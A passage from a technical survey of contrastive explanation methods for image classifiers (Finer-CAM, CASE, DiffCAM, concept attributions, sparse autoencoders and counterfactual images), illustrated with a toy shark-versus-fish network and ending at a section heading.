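The number $\gamma$ sets the strength of the comparison. At 0 the method is ordinary Grad-CAM, and at 1 it maps the logit margin. By default, it uses 0.6 and averages the comparisons with *T* = 3 similar classes before applying ReLU:

$$L^c = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\frac{1}{T}\sum_t\sum_k \alpha_k^{c,t}A^k\Big)$$

With fish as the target and shark as the only comparison class, the toy network gets these channel weights:

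| Channel | γ = 0 | γ = 0.6 | γ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fins | 1.0 | 0.40 | 0 |
| Blue water | 0.8 | 0.32 | 0 |
| Scales | 1.2 | 1.44 | 1.6 |
| Gill slits | −0.6 | −1.56 | −2.2 |

At the default setting, fins and water keep 40% of their weight, so the map still shows some of the shared evidence. This may help a viewer see where the animal is, but it also makes the map partly sensitive to the weight shift, which doesn't affect the margin. Adding 2 to every class's gill-slit weight changes no prediction, yet it moves the middle entry for gill slits from −1.56 to −0.76, while the entry for γ = 1 stays at −2.2. For explaining an error, γ = 1 is therefore the better choice, even if another setting produces a better-looking map.

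Subtracting two finished Grad-CAM maps gives a different result, because ReLU has already set their negative values to zero. At the position behind the shark's head, the weighted sum was 4.6 for shark and −1.2 for fish, a difference of 5.8. The finished fish map has a zero there, so subtracting it from the shark map gives only 4.6. The weighted sum for dolphin at that position is −1.7, which is 0.5 lower than for fish, but the finished fish and dolphin maps both have zeros there, so their difference is 0. Zhang, Gu and colleagues show examples where subtracting finished maps left a noisy background and Finer-CAM left a clean one.

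To score comparative maps, they use the relative drop from their test of comparison classes, or relative confidence drop in full. It subtracts the fall in the most similar class's probability from the fall in the target's:

$$RD = (p^c-p^c_*)-(p^d-p^d_*)$$

The starred probabilities are those after masking the brightest 5% of the image. Suppose masking the glint lowers the fish probability from 60% to 35% and raises the shark probability from 37% to 60%. The relative drop is then 0.25 + 0.23 = 0.48. If masking lowered both probabilities equally, the relative drop would be zero.

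The researchers compared this with the deletion score, a standard measure that removes pixels one after another, starting with the brightest in the heatmap, and averages the target's probability as they are removed. Lower scores are better. For the main tests, they trained a linear classifier on image features from a CLIP vision transformer. The table shows the results for Grad-CAM with and without the comparison.

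| Collection | Relative drop, Grad-CAM | Relative drop, Finer-CAM | Deletion, Grad-CAM | Deletion, Finer-CAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birds-525 | 0.174 | 0.192 | 0.079 | 0.076 |
| CUB-200 (birds) | 0.101 | 0.112 | 0.024 | 0.024 |
| Cars | 0.055 | 0.060 | 0.024 | 0.024 |
| Aircraft | 0.097 | 0.113 | 0.039 | 0.039 |
| FishVista (fish) | 0.177 | 0.193 | 0.037 | 0.039 |

Finer-CAM improved relative drop in 29 of 30 combinations of five collections, two sets of image features and three underlying heatmap methods, though the gains were small. The exception was Score-CAM on Birds-525 with features from DINOv2, a network trained without labels. Deletion scores hardly changed. Zhang, Gu and colleagues argue that deletion is the wrong test because it ignores the similar class. That is reasonable, but it means most of the evidence rests on relative drop, a measure they designed themselves and that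 comparing with the runner-up directly optimises.

On CUB-200, the method also raised the share of the map's total brightness that fell inside the box around the bird, from 0.582 to 0.629. This suggests that the comparison removes some background, but it doesn't show that the model used the remaining regions to tell the species apart.

The failures are more worrying for error analysis. In some pictures, Grad-CAM highlighted large areas outside the object and Finer-CAM did no better, and the researchers found that the classifier had often given a wrong answer for these pictures. The averages in the table combine right and wrong answers. The Birds-525 result mostly describes right answers, because the classifier was right 95% of the time. On FishVista it was right only 65% of the time and the gain was similar, which is mildly encouraging.

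The ReLU removes negative values, so a Finer-CAM map shows only the evidence that favours the target class. Zhang, Gu and colleagues also reverse the subtraction to find evidence for the similar class, but a single two-colour map of the margin shows the evidence for both.

Finer-CAM also works with Score-CAM, which doesn't use gradients. For each channel, Score-CAM masks the image with that channel's feature map and runs the network on the result. The comparative version weights the channel by the target's logit in that run, minus the target's logit for a blank input, minus γ times the similar class's logit. This is useful when gradients are unreliable or unavailable, but it requires one run per channel.

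### CASE

CASE, the method of Williamson and colleagues, passed their class-sensitivity test on every network they tried. It needs a confusion matrix from a separate set of pictures as well as the network and the target class *u*. From the matrix it takes the three classes that the network most often confuses with *u*. It computes the gradient of each class's score with respect to the last feature maps and averages the three into $\bar\gamma$. (This $\bar\gamma$ is a list of gradients, unrelated to Finer-CAM's comparison strength.) Then it removes from the target's gradient $\gamma_u$ the part that points in the same direction:

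$$\gamma_u^{\perp} = \gamma_u-\frac{\langle\gamma_u,\bar\gamma\rangle}{\lVert\bar\gamma\rVert^2+\epsilon}\,\bar\gamma$$

The angle brackets mean multiplying the two gradients entry by entry and summing the products, and $\epsilon$ is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. The method multiplies the feature maps by what is left, sums the results and applies ReLU.

The formula takes the confused classes from the target's row of the confusion matrix. If the rows are the true classes, as in the toy matrix, the row for "fish" shows how the network labels images of fish. Someone investigating sharks labelled as fish needs the column for "fish", which shows which classes the network labels as fish. The simplest solution is to compare only with the true class, "shark". Williamson and colleagues tried 1, 3, 5 and 10 confused classes and found little difference in their two measures.

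The stated aim is to keep only features that are uniquely predictive of the target. Their example is telling a tiger shark from a great white by removing the marine features that both share. But the projection doesn't guarantee this for individual features. With shark as the only comparison class, it gives these channel weights for fish in the toy network:

| Channel | Original fish weight | After CASE | After CASE, with 2 added to every class's gill-slit weight |
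|---|---|---|---|
| Fins | 1.0 | 0.95 | 0.58 |
| Blue water | 0.8 | 0.76 | 0.46 |
| Scales | 1.2 | 1.22 | 1.37 |
| Gill slits | −0.6 | −0.67 | −0.11 |

Fins keep 95% of their weight, although they are equally good evidence for shark. In this example, CASE is equivalent to Finer-CAM with γ set by a formula. The formula gives only 0.05 because the classes' disagreement over scales and gill slits almost cancels their agreement over fins and water. The last column shows that the result also changes when the weights are shifted in a way that affects no prediction. Subtracting the average gradient over all classes from each class's gradient before applying CASE would fix this second problem. How serious either problem is in a real network depends on how similar the classes' gradients are.

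Williamson and colleagues did check for the opposite problem. If the target's gradient pointed almost exactly the same way as the average of the others, the projection would leave almost nothing to map. They measured the length of the remainder as a fraction of the original gradient's length, and in 4,774 maps it was never below one ten-thousandth. This rules out near-total cancellation on the pictures they used, but a remainder of 1% would have passed. As in their class-sensitivity test, they used only correctly classified pictures, so the check doesn't cover errors.

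To measure fidelity, they masked the brightest 5% of each map and recorded how far the predicted class's probability fell. A larger fall counts as higher fidelity.

| Method | ConvNeXt | DenseNet | ResNet | VGG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CASE | 0.205 | 0.116 | 0.141 | 0.132 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.192 | 0.113 | 0.136 | 0.133 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 0.187 | 0.124 | 0.140 | 0.102 |
| LayerCAM | 0.169 | 0.125 | 0.141 | 0.154 |
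| Score-CAM | 0.206 | 0.125 | 0.135 | 0.147 |
| Ablation-CAM | 0.170 | 0.114 | 0.134 | 0.135 |

CASE was significantly better than LayerCAM and Ablation-CAM on ConvNeXt. On DenseNet and ResNet, no method differed significantly from CASE. On VGG, LayerCAM and Score-CAM were significantly better than CASE. Williamson and colleagues also list Grad-CAM++ among the methods that beat CASE on VGG, but Grad-CAM++ is well behind CASE in their own figures.

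There is no particular reason to expect a comparative map to do best on this test. Masking fins lowers the fish probability if it makes some third class more likely, even when fins don't help the model separate fish from sharks. Williamson and colleagues make a similar point about VGG, where they suspect the classes share much of their evidence. They recommend CASE for finding what separates plausible classes, and other methods for producing the largest fall in confidence. They didn't test CASE against any other contrastive method.

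### DiffCAM

*DiffCAM* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) replaces the comparison class with a group of reference pictures. Its motivating example is a student who fails a language test. The student writes as well as those who passed but reads much worse, so reading explains the failure better than writing does. A gradient method would attribute the failure to writing, because writing usually determines the result.

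The method averages each feature map over its positions, which gives one list of numbers *z* for the picture and another for each reference. It then looks for the weighting of the channels that puts the picture as far as possible from the references' average $\hat\mu$, relative to how much the references differ among themselves. The best weighting is

$$w^* = S_v^{-1}(z-\hat\mu)$$

where $S_v$ is a matrix that records how the channels vary, separately and together, across the references. The heatmap is the sum of the feature maps, each multiplied by its entry in $w^*$.

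If the channels vary independently, each weight is just the difference from the average divided by the square of the spread, apart from a constant factor. Suppose the references are sharks that the toy network labelled correctly:

| Channel | This picture | Reference average | Spread (standard deviation) | DiffCAM weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fins | 2.0 | 2.2 | 0.5 | −0.8 |
| Blue water | 1.5 | 1.0 | 0.8 | +0.8 |
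| Scales | 1.0 | 0.1 | 0.3 | +10 |
| Gill slits | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.25 | −8 |

Water and gill slits both differ from the average by 0.5, but gill slits get ten times the weight because they vary much less from shark to shark. The heatmap would highlight the glint, but it couldn't show where gill evidence was missing, because a channel adds nothing to the map where its values are zero. An analyst should therefore also look at the list of weights.

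The choice of reference pictures determines what the heatmap explains. References from all the other classes show what generally distinguishes the picture's class, while references from a single comparison class show how the two classes differ. References from the picture's own class are particularly useful for explaining errors. Li, Zhao and colleagues compared handwritten zeros that a network had misread, mostly as sixes, with the zeros in the training set. The heatmaps highlighted breaks in the loop and stray curves or dots. This comparison is similar to asking why one shark was labelled a fish when another was labelled a shark, which is the question that best suits Lipton's theory.

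DiffCAM doesn't use class scores, so it also works on networks trained without labels. But a difference it finds may not have affected the decision. If all the reference sharks were in open water and the misclassified one was near a reef, DiffCAM could highlight the reef even if it raised the fish and shark scores equally. The channel's share of the logit margin would show whether the reef mattered.

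The size of the reference group also matters. For ImageNet, Li and colleagues used the average features of the 100 most similar classes as references. ResNet-50 has 2,048 channels in its last layer, and 100 references can vary in at most 99 independent directions, so at least 1,949 directions show no variation. To keep the formula from dividing by zero, they add a small constant to the matrix, but the constant then determines how heavily differences in those directions count. With few references, users would be wise to try several values of the constant and see whether the map changes.

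DiffCAM located ImageNet objects about as well as LayerCAM, the best of the older methods. For pairs of similar bird species, its maps scored 0.20 for overlap with the body parts that annotators marked as different, compared with 0.15 for GALORE, an earlier comparative heatmap method. For randomly paired species, DiffCAM scored 0.18 and another method scored slightly higher, at 0.20. These overlap scores measure agreement with people, but a network may separate two species by something the annotators didn't mark. A masking test on ImageNet comes closer to measuring what the network uses, and the researchers describe DiffCAM's results on it only as competitive.

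### Choosing a method

Eshghi, Saadatfar and colleagues (2026), in *Class Activation Mapping in Explainable Computer Vision*, reviewed 57 papers on this family of heatmap methods. They see a shift from explaining one class score towards comparisons, but find that researchers measure success in incompatible ways. Finer-CAM, CASE and DiffCAM are an example, since their papers use different networks and main tests, and none compares its method with the other two. Analysts therefore can't rank these methods by their scores, and the choice depends mainly on the question and what they can access.

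For a known error between two classes, the best starting point is Finer-CAM with γ = 1, the true class as the only comparison and no ReLU. These settings produce a map of the logit margin. DiffCAM can then show how the picture differs from correctly labelled ones. Computing time is rarely an obstacle. Piland and colleagues measured 52 milliseconds for a Grad-CAM map, about 50 for maps of a logit difference and 1,160 for Score-CAM.

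| Method | Question it suits | Access needed | Cost per picture | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contrastive excitation backpropagation | Which object in a crowded picture belongs to this class? | Weights and activations of several layers | One backward pass with special rules | Normally compares a class with its own opposite |
| Contrastive relevance propagation | The same, in finer detail | Weights and activations of all layers | About two backward passes with special rules | Maps for similar classes stay similar |
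| Loss towards a comparison class (Prabhushankar and colleagues) | What counts against this class? | Gradients and last feature maps | One backward pass | Mixes in other likely classes |
| Finer-CAM | Why this class rather than one or more similar ones? | Gradients and last feature maps | One backward pass | Default setting keeps 40% of evidence that both classes share equally |
| Finer-CAM with Score-CAM | The same, without gradients | Last feature maps and logits | One forward pass per channel | Slow |
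| CASE | What sets this class apart from those the network confuses with it? | Gradients, last feature maps and a confusion matrix | Four backward passes with three comparison classes | Can leave shared evidence in place |
| DiffCAM | How does this picture differ from those? | Last feature maps for the picture and the references | One forward pass, once the references are ready | The difference may not have affected the decision |

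## Explaining the difference with named features

A map of the logit margin combines all the evidence in one place into a single value. On the patch behind the toy shark's head, the scaly glint adds 0.8 points for fish and the gill slit adds 6.6 points for shark, but the map shows only the net 5.8 points for shark. Some methods avoid this by dividing the margin among concepts instead of places. A concept here is a direction in the network's internal activity (a particular mix of channels) that corresponds to something a person can name, such as a fin.

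### Extracting concepts and dividing the margin

Visser and colleagues call their method contrastive concept importance. It finds the concepts automatically, using a technique called non-negative matrix factorisation. They run images or crops through the network and record the channel values in a table *A*, with one row per crop and one column per channel. The technique then finds two smaller tables whose product comes as close to *A* as possible:

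$$A \approx U W^{\top}, \qquad U \ge 0,\; W \ge 0$$

*W* describes each concept as a mix of channels, and *U* gives the amount of each concept in each crop. No entry can be negative, so concepts can only add to each other, which tends to produce recognisable parts. The analyst decides how many concepts to extract and names each one by looking at the crops that contain the most of it. For a new picture, *W* stays fixed and the program finds the amounts that best rebuild the picture's channel values.

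The next step applies integrated gradients to these amounts instead of to pixels. If $u_i$ is the amount of concept *i* in the picture, its share of the margin is

$$u_i\int_0^1 \frac{\partial M_{a,b}(\alpha u)}{\partial u_i}\,d\alpha$$

The calculation starts with every concept's amount at zero, raises the amounts steadily to their actual values, and adds up how strongly the margin responds to each concept along the way. If only a linear layer follows the concepts, the response is constant, and each concept's share is its amount multiplied by the effect of one unit on the margin.

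Suppose the factorisation found two concepts in the toy picture of the shark with the scaly glint:

| Concept | Channels in one unit | Amount | Effect on fish logit | Effect on shark logit | Share of margin, fish minus shark |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Animal in water | Fins 1, blue water 0.75 | 2 | +3.2 | +3.2 | 0 |
| Skin behind the head | Scales 1, gill slits 0.5 | 1 | +0.9 | +0.4 | +0.5 |

The shares add up to the margin of 0.5, and the first concept is correctly identified as shared evidence. But the second concept looks like partly shared evidence even though it combines scales, which favour fish by 1.6, with gill slits, which favour shark by 1.1. Such an explanation therefore depends on the extracted concepts as much as on the arithmetic, so analysts should check whether the crops for each concept show only one feature.

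Shares can also be averaged over many pictures, such as all the sharks that a network labelled as fish. Visser and colleagues compute both the average share and the average absolute share, which ignores sign. If a concept's average share is near zero but its average absolute share is large, the concept matters but favours different classes in different pictures.

### Beagles and foxhounds

Visser and colleagues tested the method on a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, with ten concepts per class. Their main example compares the beagle with the English foxhound, a similar dog that the network often confuses with it. They extracted the concepts for the class "beagle" and ranked them twice, once by importance for the beagle score alone and once by share of the margin over foxhound.

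The rankings differed. Concept 2 had a strongly negative share of the margin, so it favoured the foxhound, although in the ordinary ranking it would look like evidence for a beagle. Concept 9 was important for the beagle score but mattered much less for the choice between the two breeds.

Splitting each share into its effects on the two logits explains why. Several important concepts raised the beagle score a lot but also raised the foxhound score, so they were mostly shared evidence of a hound or a dog. The same ten concepts better separated the beagle from the Rhodesian ridgeback, a breed the network confuses with it less often. Several raised the beagle score while barely raising the ridgeback score or slightly lowering it. This suggests that the network confuses beagles with foxhounds partly because it has little evidence that separates them, rather than because one misleading feature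 outweighs the rest. If so, more training pictures that show the difference would probably help more than removing a single bad cue. However, two pairs of breeds are too few to establish that this holds generally.

To check the rankings, the researchers removed concepts in order and measured the margin. They did this in two ways. One sets the concept's amount to zero and rebuilds the channel values from the remaining concepts. With a linear last layer, this changes the rebuilt margin by exactly the concept's share, so it's hardly an independent test. The other starts from the network's original activity *a* and subtracts the part that lies along the concept's direction $\hat w$:

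$$a' = a - \langle a, \hat w\rangle\,\hat w$$

This is a better test because it doesn't depend on the rebuilt values. Across 202 pairs of ImageNet classes, removing the top two concepts this way moved the margin in the expected direction more than removing random concepts did. The advantage over the ordinary single-class ranking was clearest for concepts that favoured the comparison class, which makes sense because a ranking for "beagle" already includes most of the concepts that support "beagle".

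Another test measured whether the top concepts were specific to the pair. For 12 target classes, the researchers moved the comparison class further and further away in the WordNet hierarchy. Each time they removed the top two concepts and compared the change in the pair's margin with the change in a broader margin, such as all dogs against everything else:

$$S = \frac{\Delta_{\text{pair}}}{\Delta_{\text{pair}}+\Delta_{\text{group}}}$$

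The denominator also includes a tiny constant. A value near 0.5 means the removal affected both margins about equally. The score tended to rise as the comparison class became more distant. Much of this rise follows from the subtraction, since two unrelated classes have little shared evidence to cancel. The low scores for beagle and foxhound at the level of dogs and carnivores are more informative. Even the concepts that best separated the two breeds were largely about being a dog, so ten concepts may be too few for the pairs that error analysts care about most.

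Visser and colleagues note that the factorisation loses information, so the shares add up to the margin of the rebuilt activity, not the network's actual margin. They also trust the ranking and signs of the shares more than their exact sizes. Many errors have narrow margins, so an analyst should at least check that the rebuilt activity still produces the wrong label.

The other limitation is that each set of concepts comes from one class. A set extracted from pictures of fish might contain no concept for gill slits, so it couldn't show that gill slits counted in favour of shark. The formula also works with concepts from the comparison class or from both classes, which would be better for explaining why a shark was labelled as a fish. The published experiments used only the target class's concepts.

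### The smallest set of concepts that changes the label

A list of shares can be long. *Toward Simple and Robust Contrastive Explanations for Image Classification* (2025) treats each of 512 channels as a concept. It pairs a picture of a teapot with the most similar picture of a vase, drops the concepts that appear in both and lists the rest. Even when it kept only the concepts accounting for the top quarter of total relevance, the median list had about 17 entries, some of which may have no obvious name.

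A shorter answer is the smallest set of concepts to add to a picture or delete from it so that the classifier assigns it to a specified other class. *CoCoX* (Akula, Wang and Zhu, 2020) introduced this idea under the name "fault-lines". In *CX-ToM* (2021), adding stripes changes the label from dog to thylacine, and changing it from goat to sheep requires adding wool and removing the beard and horns. For the toy shark, either removing the scales or raising the gill-slit value from 0.5 to just above 0.73 would be enough.

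*Meaningfully Debugging Model Mistakes using Conceptual Counterfactual Explanations* (2021) applies a similar idea to errors, such as a zebra labelled as an African hunting dog. Unlike CoCoX, it adds constraints meant to keep the concept changes valid. It can also analyse a batch of errors together.

*Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models* (Canizales, Gopinath and colleagues, 2026) defines a contrastive explanation as a set of concepts where erasing all of them changes the prediction but erasing only some of them doesn't. The method searches for every such set. This can reveal causes that removing one concept at a time would miss. For example, if a shark appears beside two small fish, and either fish is enough for the answer "fish", removing just one won't change the answer.

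They start with a word for each concept and write captions for it, such as "a photo of a taxi", which CLIP's text encoder turns into a direction. They also learn a linear translation from the classifier's internal activity to CLIP's, and another one back. To erase a concept, they translate the picture's activity into CLIP's, remove the concept, translate the result back and run the rest of the classifier on it. They compared three ways of removing a concept, including their own, which makes the smallest change that brings the concept's score to zero without changing the other concepts' scores.

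One experiment examined pictures of trucks that a ResNet-18 had misclassified. The most common explanation was "taxi" (55% of the pictures), "van" (65%) or "Civic" (75%), presumably the Honda, depending on how the researchers erased concepts. All three suggest that the network had detected something like a car, but because the exact word varied, it shouldn't be taken too literally.

The search can produce hundreds or thousands of sets for one picture. But in most of the groups that Canizales and colleagues studied, ten or fewer sets were enough to cover all the pictures, and sets of one or two concepts usually applied to the most pictures. An analyst can therefore collect the sets for all the sharks labelled as fish and read only the most common ones.

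They also search for sets of concepts that are enough to keep the prediction when everything else is erased. To make this search manageable, they assume that restoring an erased concept never turns the network away from its original answer. This held in 53% to 99% of cases in their tests, depending on the model and the pictures. They prove that the contrastive sets don't need this assumption, so those sets are safer to use.

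This definition is too broad for comparing two classes, because it allows the prediction to change to any class. An analyst should keep only the sets that change the prediction to the comparison class, as CoCoX does by specifying that class in advance.

Some of the explanations were also strange. For satellite pictures of lakes that a VGG-19 had labelled as pasture, erasing "sea" changed the prediction every time, but erasing "mosquito" also changed it for 97% of the pictures, even though mosquitoes aren't visible from a satellite. Canizales and colleagues suspect that translation problems may explain why VGG produced more implausible concepts than the other models. The translation worked worst for VGG and, with one erasure method, often changed the prediction even when no concept had been erased.

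Canizales and colleagues then used an image generator to remove concepts from the pictures, such as the sea and the freight around a ship. Erasing the same concepts inside the network had changed the prediction, but 96% of the edited pictures kept their original class. The removed concepts were still present in the network's activity. The researchers conclude that context may activate them, so that a ship activates "sea" even on a white background. The direction called "sea" may instead also contain much of the network's information about ships. In either case, a minimal set explains how the last part of the network uses the network's internal activity, but doesn't necessarily identify what in the picture caused the prediction.

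### Why a hammerhead contains a "lobster hammer"

A concept bottleneck model has named concepts built in. It scores how strongly each concept is present in a picture, then adds up these scores, with different weights for each class, to get the logits. The margin between two classes therefore divides exactly into one share per concept. Each share is the concept's score multiplied by the difference between its weights for the two classes.

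*CLIP-Free, Label Free, Unsupervised Concept Bottleneck Models* (Sammani, Fischer and Deligiannis, 2025) converts an existing classifier into such a model without labelled concepts. A small trained network translates the classifier's image features into the space of a text encoder, which gives words with related meanings similar lists of numbers. A picture's score for a concept is the similarity between the picture's translated features and the concept's text, and the concept's weight for a class is the similarity between the concept's text and the class name.

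As an example, Sammani and colleagues compared the concepts that the model detected most often in pictures of hammerhead sharks and tiger sharks. Two of the hammerhead's top concepts, "harpoon" and "lobster hammer", were missing from the tiger shark's. They write that both are distinctive of the hammerhead's head and drive the prediction.

These concepts may come from language rather than from the images. "Hammerhead" and "lobster hammer" share a word, so a text encoder will probably represent them similarly whatever the animal looks like. The small network learns to place pictures of hammerheads near the text "an image of a hammerhead", so they will also end up near "lobster hammer". Harpoons are associated with hunting large sea animals, so "harpoon" could come from language too. The researchers normally filter out the words in a class name and closely related terms, but they didn't do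 so in this example.

They acknowledge that a class name can bring up concepts related to the wrong meaning of the word. The class "drake", a male duck, brought up "Rihanna" and "lyric" because the text encoder associated the word more strongly with the musician than with the bird. They report that such associations made up only about 0.01% of the prediction score, and that "duck" was also among the top concepts. But that figure covers only associations with the wrong meaning of a word, and "lobster hammer" may be a different case. One could test this by renaming the class with the hammerhead's scientific name, *Sphyrna*, retraining the translation and checking whether the concept still appears.

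To explain why one class outscored the other in a particular picture, the analyst would need each concept's share of the margin between the two scores, because the comparison only counts how often the concepts occur in each class. The converted model must also make the same error as the original. Converting a ResNet-50 lowered its ImageNet accuracy from 76.1% to 73.9%, so the two versions disagree on at least some pictures.

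### Sparse autoencoders

Sparse autoencoders need neither the word list nor a separate set of concepts for each class. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that learns to rebuild another network's activity from a much larger set of features, only a few of which are active at a time. Visser and colleagues suggest using these features as a shared set of concepts for all classes.

In *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders*, Sharma (2026) trained a sparse autoencoder on a ConvNeXt that distinguishes 70 families of aircraft with 92% accuracy. The autoencoder expanded the 768 channels of the last feature layer into 8,192 features and preserved 99.8% of the variation in the original activity. One feature responded to the cabin windows of business jets and another to those of commercial airliners. A heatmap would have highlighted the windows in both cases, whereas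 concepts can distinguish the two kinds. Other features were less consistent, such as one that responded mainly to the rear landing gear of the Boeing 737 but sometimes to the engine.

Sharma chose eight interpretable features and suppressed them one at a time, measuring the margin between the true class and the highest-scoring other class. The effects were small and no prediction changed, which suggests that the network's evidence is spread over many features. An analyst looking for the cause of an error may therefore have to examine groups of features, as Canizales and colleagues do with words.

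With thousands of features, the analyst also needs a way to choose which to examine. *Exploring Text Classification Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) makes a separate confusion matrix for each feature from the examples that activate it. The user picks a true class and a predicted class, and the program ranks the features by how closely they are associated with that error. The method was designed for text, but it does not depend on words. Suppose a feature is active in 40 of the toy classifier's 300 test pictures, and 18 of those 40 are sharks labelled as fish. This error makes up 45% of the pictures that activate the feature but 9% of all the pictures, so the feature is worth examining. It may still accompany the error without causing it, so the next step is to compute its share of the margin.

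No published study appears to have divided the margin between two image classes among the features of a sparse autoencoder. The closest work may be *ClasSAE* (2026), which ties features to classes during training and has a contrastive version that penalises links to other classes. This should make the features easier to assign to a class, but it could also hide the shared evidence an analyst needs to understand why two classes are close. Sparse autoencoders trained on the same data learn different features, according to the title of a paper cited in *ClasSAE*, so analysts should train more than one before relying on a feature.

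## Changing the image until the other class wins

Attribution maps and concept shares divide up the evidence that a picture contains, but an error can also come from evidence that the picture lacks. Suppose the frame cuts off a shark's fins, and the toy network with channels for body, water, fin and scales labels the picture "fish":

| Channel | Pooled value | Share of fish logit | Share of shark logit | Share of margin, fish minus shark |
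|---|---|---|---|---|
| Body | 3 | 3.30 | 3.00 | +0.30 |
| Water | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.40 | −0.15 |
| Fin | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Scales | 0.5 | 0.60 | 0 | +0.60 |
| **Total** | | **4.15** | **3.40** | **+0.75** |

The fin's share is zero, so no heatmap of this picture can highlight it. Removing any one channel doesn't help either, because fish still wins. But a fin value of 0.6 would put shark ahead, since each unit of fin adds 1.3 points more to the shark score than to the fish score. To find a cause like this, the analyst has to make a counterfactual image by adding something to the picture.

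### Evidence that isn't there

In medicine, a pertinent negative is a symptom whose absence helps with a diagnosis. A patient with a cough, a cold and a fever but no sputum or chills probably has flu, because sputum and chills would have suggested pneumonia. *Explanations based on the Missing* (Dhurandhar, Chen and colleagues, 2018) applied the idea to neural networks. A missing fin is a pertinent negative for "fish" because its absence supports that class, whereas a feature with a negative share, such as visible gill slits, is present in the image and counts against the class.

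Their method looks for the smallest addition $\delta$ to a picture $x_0$ that changes its label from the original class *t*. It minimises

$$c\,\max\Big\{y^t(x_0+\delta)-\max_{s\neq t}y^s(x_0+\delta),\,-\kappa\Big\}+\beta\lVert\delta\rVert_1+\lVert\delta\rVert_2^2+\gamma\lVert x_0+\delta-AE(x_0+\delta)\rVert_2^2$$

The first term is the original class's score minus the highest score among the other classes, and it stops decreasing once another class leads by $\kappa$. The next two terms keep the addition small and limit it to a few pixels. *AE* is an autoencoder, a network trained to compress and rebuild images. It rebuilds unnatural images badly, so the last term penalises them. For a handwritten 3, the method found that adding a short horizontal line at the top would turn the digit into a 5.

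The formula lets the label change to any class. To find what would change it to shark, the analyst would replace the inner maximum with the shark logit. Defining an addition is harder. In the digit pictures, black is empty and anything brighter is ink. For colour photographs, Dhurandhar and colleagues suggest treating the most common pixel value as empty, but a fin is more than a set of pixels that differ in colour from the water. They tested the method on digits, invoices and brain scans, not on photographs.

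*Efficient computation of contrastive explanations* (2020) argues that finding a pertinent negative is equivalent to finding a counterfactual. Methods for making counterfactual images can therefore also find missing evidence, and most of them can replace features as well as add them.

### Borrowing parts from another picture

One way to get realistic evidence is to take it from a real photograph. Goyal, Wu and colleagues (2019), in *Counterfactual Visual Explanations*, do this in four steps:

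1. Choose a second picture that the network assigns to the comparison class.
2. Run both pictures through the convolutional layers. Each becomes a grid of cells, 7 by 7 in their network for 200 bird species, with a list of channel values in every cell.
3. Copy one cell of the second grid over one cell of the first, run the remaining layers and record the probability of the comparison class. Try all 2,401 pairs of cells and keep the best swap.
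4. Repeat with the unused cells until the comparison class wins.

Each swap marks a region in both pictures. If the region in the first picture looked like the one in the second, the prediction would move towards the comparison class. Changing the label took an average of 5.3 swaps when the two species were similar and 7.4 when the researchers picked the second species at random.

In one of the researchers' examples, the network labelled a red-winged blackbird as a bronzed cowbird, probably because the red spot on its wing was hardly visible. When they compared the picture with one of a correctly labelled blackbird, the first swap copied the red spot into it. The same method might add a fin to a picture of a mislabelled shark whose fins are hidden.

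The result depends only moderately on which picture supplies the parts. The best swap changed the same cell of the original 78% of the time when the parts came from different pictures of the same comparison species, and 42% of the time when they came from different comparison species.

The two swapped regions contained the same body part only 20% of the time. In one example, the method replaced a bird's head with another bird's long legs. Vandenhende, Mahajan and colleagues (2022), in *Making Heads or Tails*, require both regions to show the same part. They also draw on several pictures of the comparison class, which reduces the number of swaps. Another weakness is that the swap takes place inside the network, so the composite pictures that Goyal and colleagues print are only illustrations. No photograph may be able to produce a grid assembled from two animals.

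Wang and Vasconcelos (2020), in *SCOUT*, also present a pair of regions, but they get it from heatmaps without swapping anything. For a shark labelled "fish", SCOUT multiplies three maps of the picture, position by position:

$$d = a(p^{\text{fish}})\cdot\bar a(p^{\text{shark}})\cdot a(s)$$

Here *a* is an attribution map and $\bar a$ is its complement, the map's highest value minus its value at each position. The third map explains *s*, the classifier's confidence. The product is large only at positions that support fish, give little support to shark, and make the classifier confident. The method then repeats the calculation on a correctly labelled shark picture with the classes reversed. The new map could highlight a dorsal fin, and a viewer comparing the pictures would notice that the mislabelled shark has none.

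Wang and Vasconcelos added the confidence map because the other two overlap too much when the classes are similar. Their simplest confidence score is the highest class probability, which is the same number that the first map explains for the predicted class. By their formulas, the confidence map therefore adds nothing new if both maps come from the same layer. That may be why the score that worked best came from a separate network trained to predict how easy a picture is to classify.

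With VGG-16, on pairs of similar bird species, 64% of the body parts inside SCOUT's regions were ones that distinguish the species according to annotators, compared with 56% for the swapping method. With ResNet-50, the figures were 60% and 57%. SCOUT was also more than 1,000 times faster on VGG-16 and about 70 times faster on ResNet-50. But SCOUT does not change the image, so it does not confirm that the highlighted difference would reverse the label.

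### Flips that nobody can see

Adjusting the pixels directly until the shark score is highest would be simpler, but a classifier has so many inputs that tiny changes add up. Suppose taking any one of the 150,528 values in a 224 by 224 picture from black to full brightness would move the margin by 0.001. Changing all of them by 0.005 in the right direction, about one brightness level out of 255, would move the margin by 0.75, enough to relabel the shark with the missing fins. The picture would look the same as before. Researchers call such pictures adversarial examples, and they reveal almost nothing about how fins or scales affect the classification.

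Wang, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Counterfactual-based Saliency Map*, use tiny changes of this kind but don't present them as the explanation. To answer "why fish, rather than shark?", their method searches for a small change that lowers the fish logit and raises the shark logit while keeping all the other logits steady. (As printed, the formula squares both logits, so it pushes the shark logit in the right direction only if that logit is already positive.) The method then computes a map for "shark", much like Grad-CAM without the ReLU, on both the original and the changed picture, and subtracts one from the other. It splits the difference into a negative map, where the shark evidence rose, and a positive map, where it fell. It averages over several starting points and noisy copies to make the maps more stable.

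For the question "why flamingo, rather than spoonbill?", Grad-CAM's maps for the two birds looked much alike. The negative map highlighted the head, and the positive map covered the body. Wang and colleagues describe the body as what the two birds have in common, so the positive map apparently still included shared evidence.

Keeping the other logits steady prevents the change from pushing the picture towards a third class. Wang and colleagues also argue that limiting the size of the change keeps the picture close to natural images. But their limit allows a typical change of about 0.005 per pixel value, the same size as the invisible change in the example above. The negative map may therefore show where the network is easiest to fool rather than where a real spoonbill would look different. Comparing it with maps from real spoonbill pictures would help distinguish these two possibilities.

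### Letting a generator draw the change

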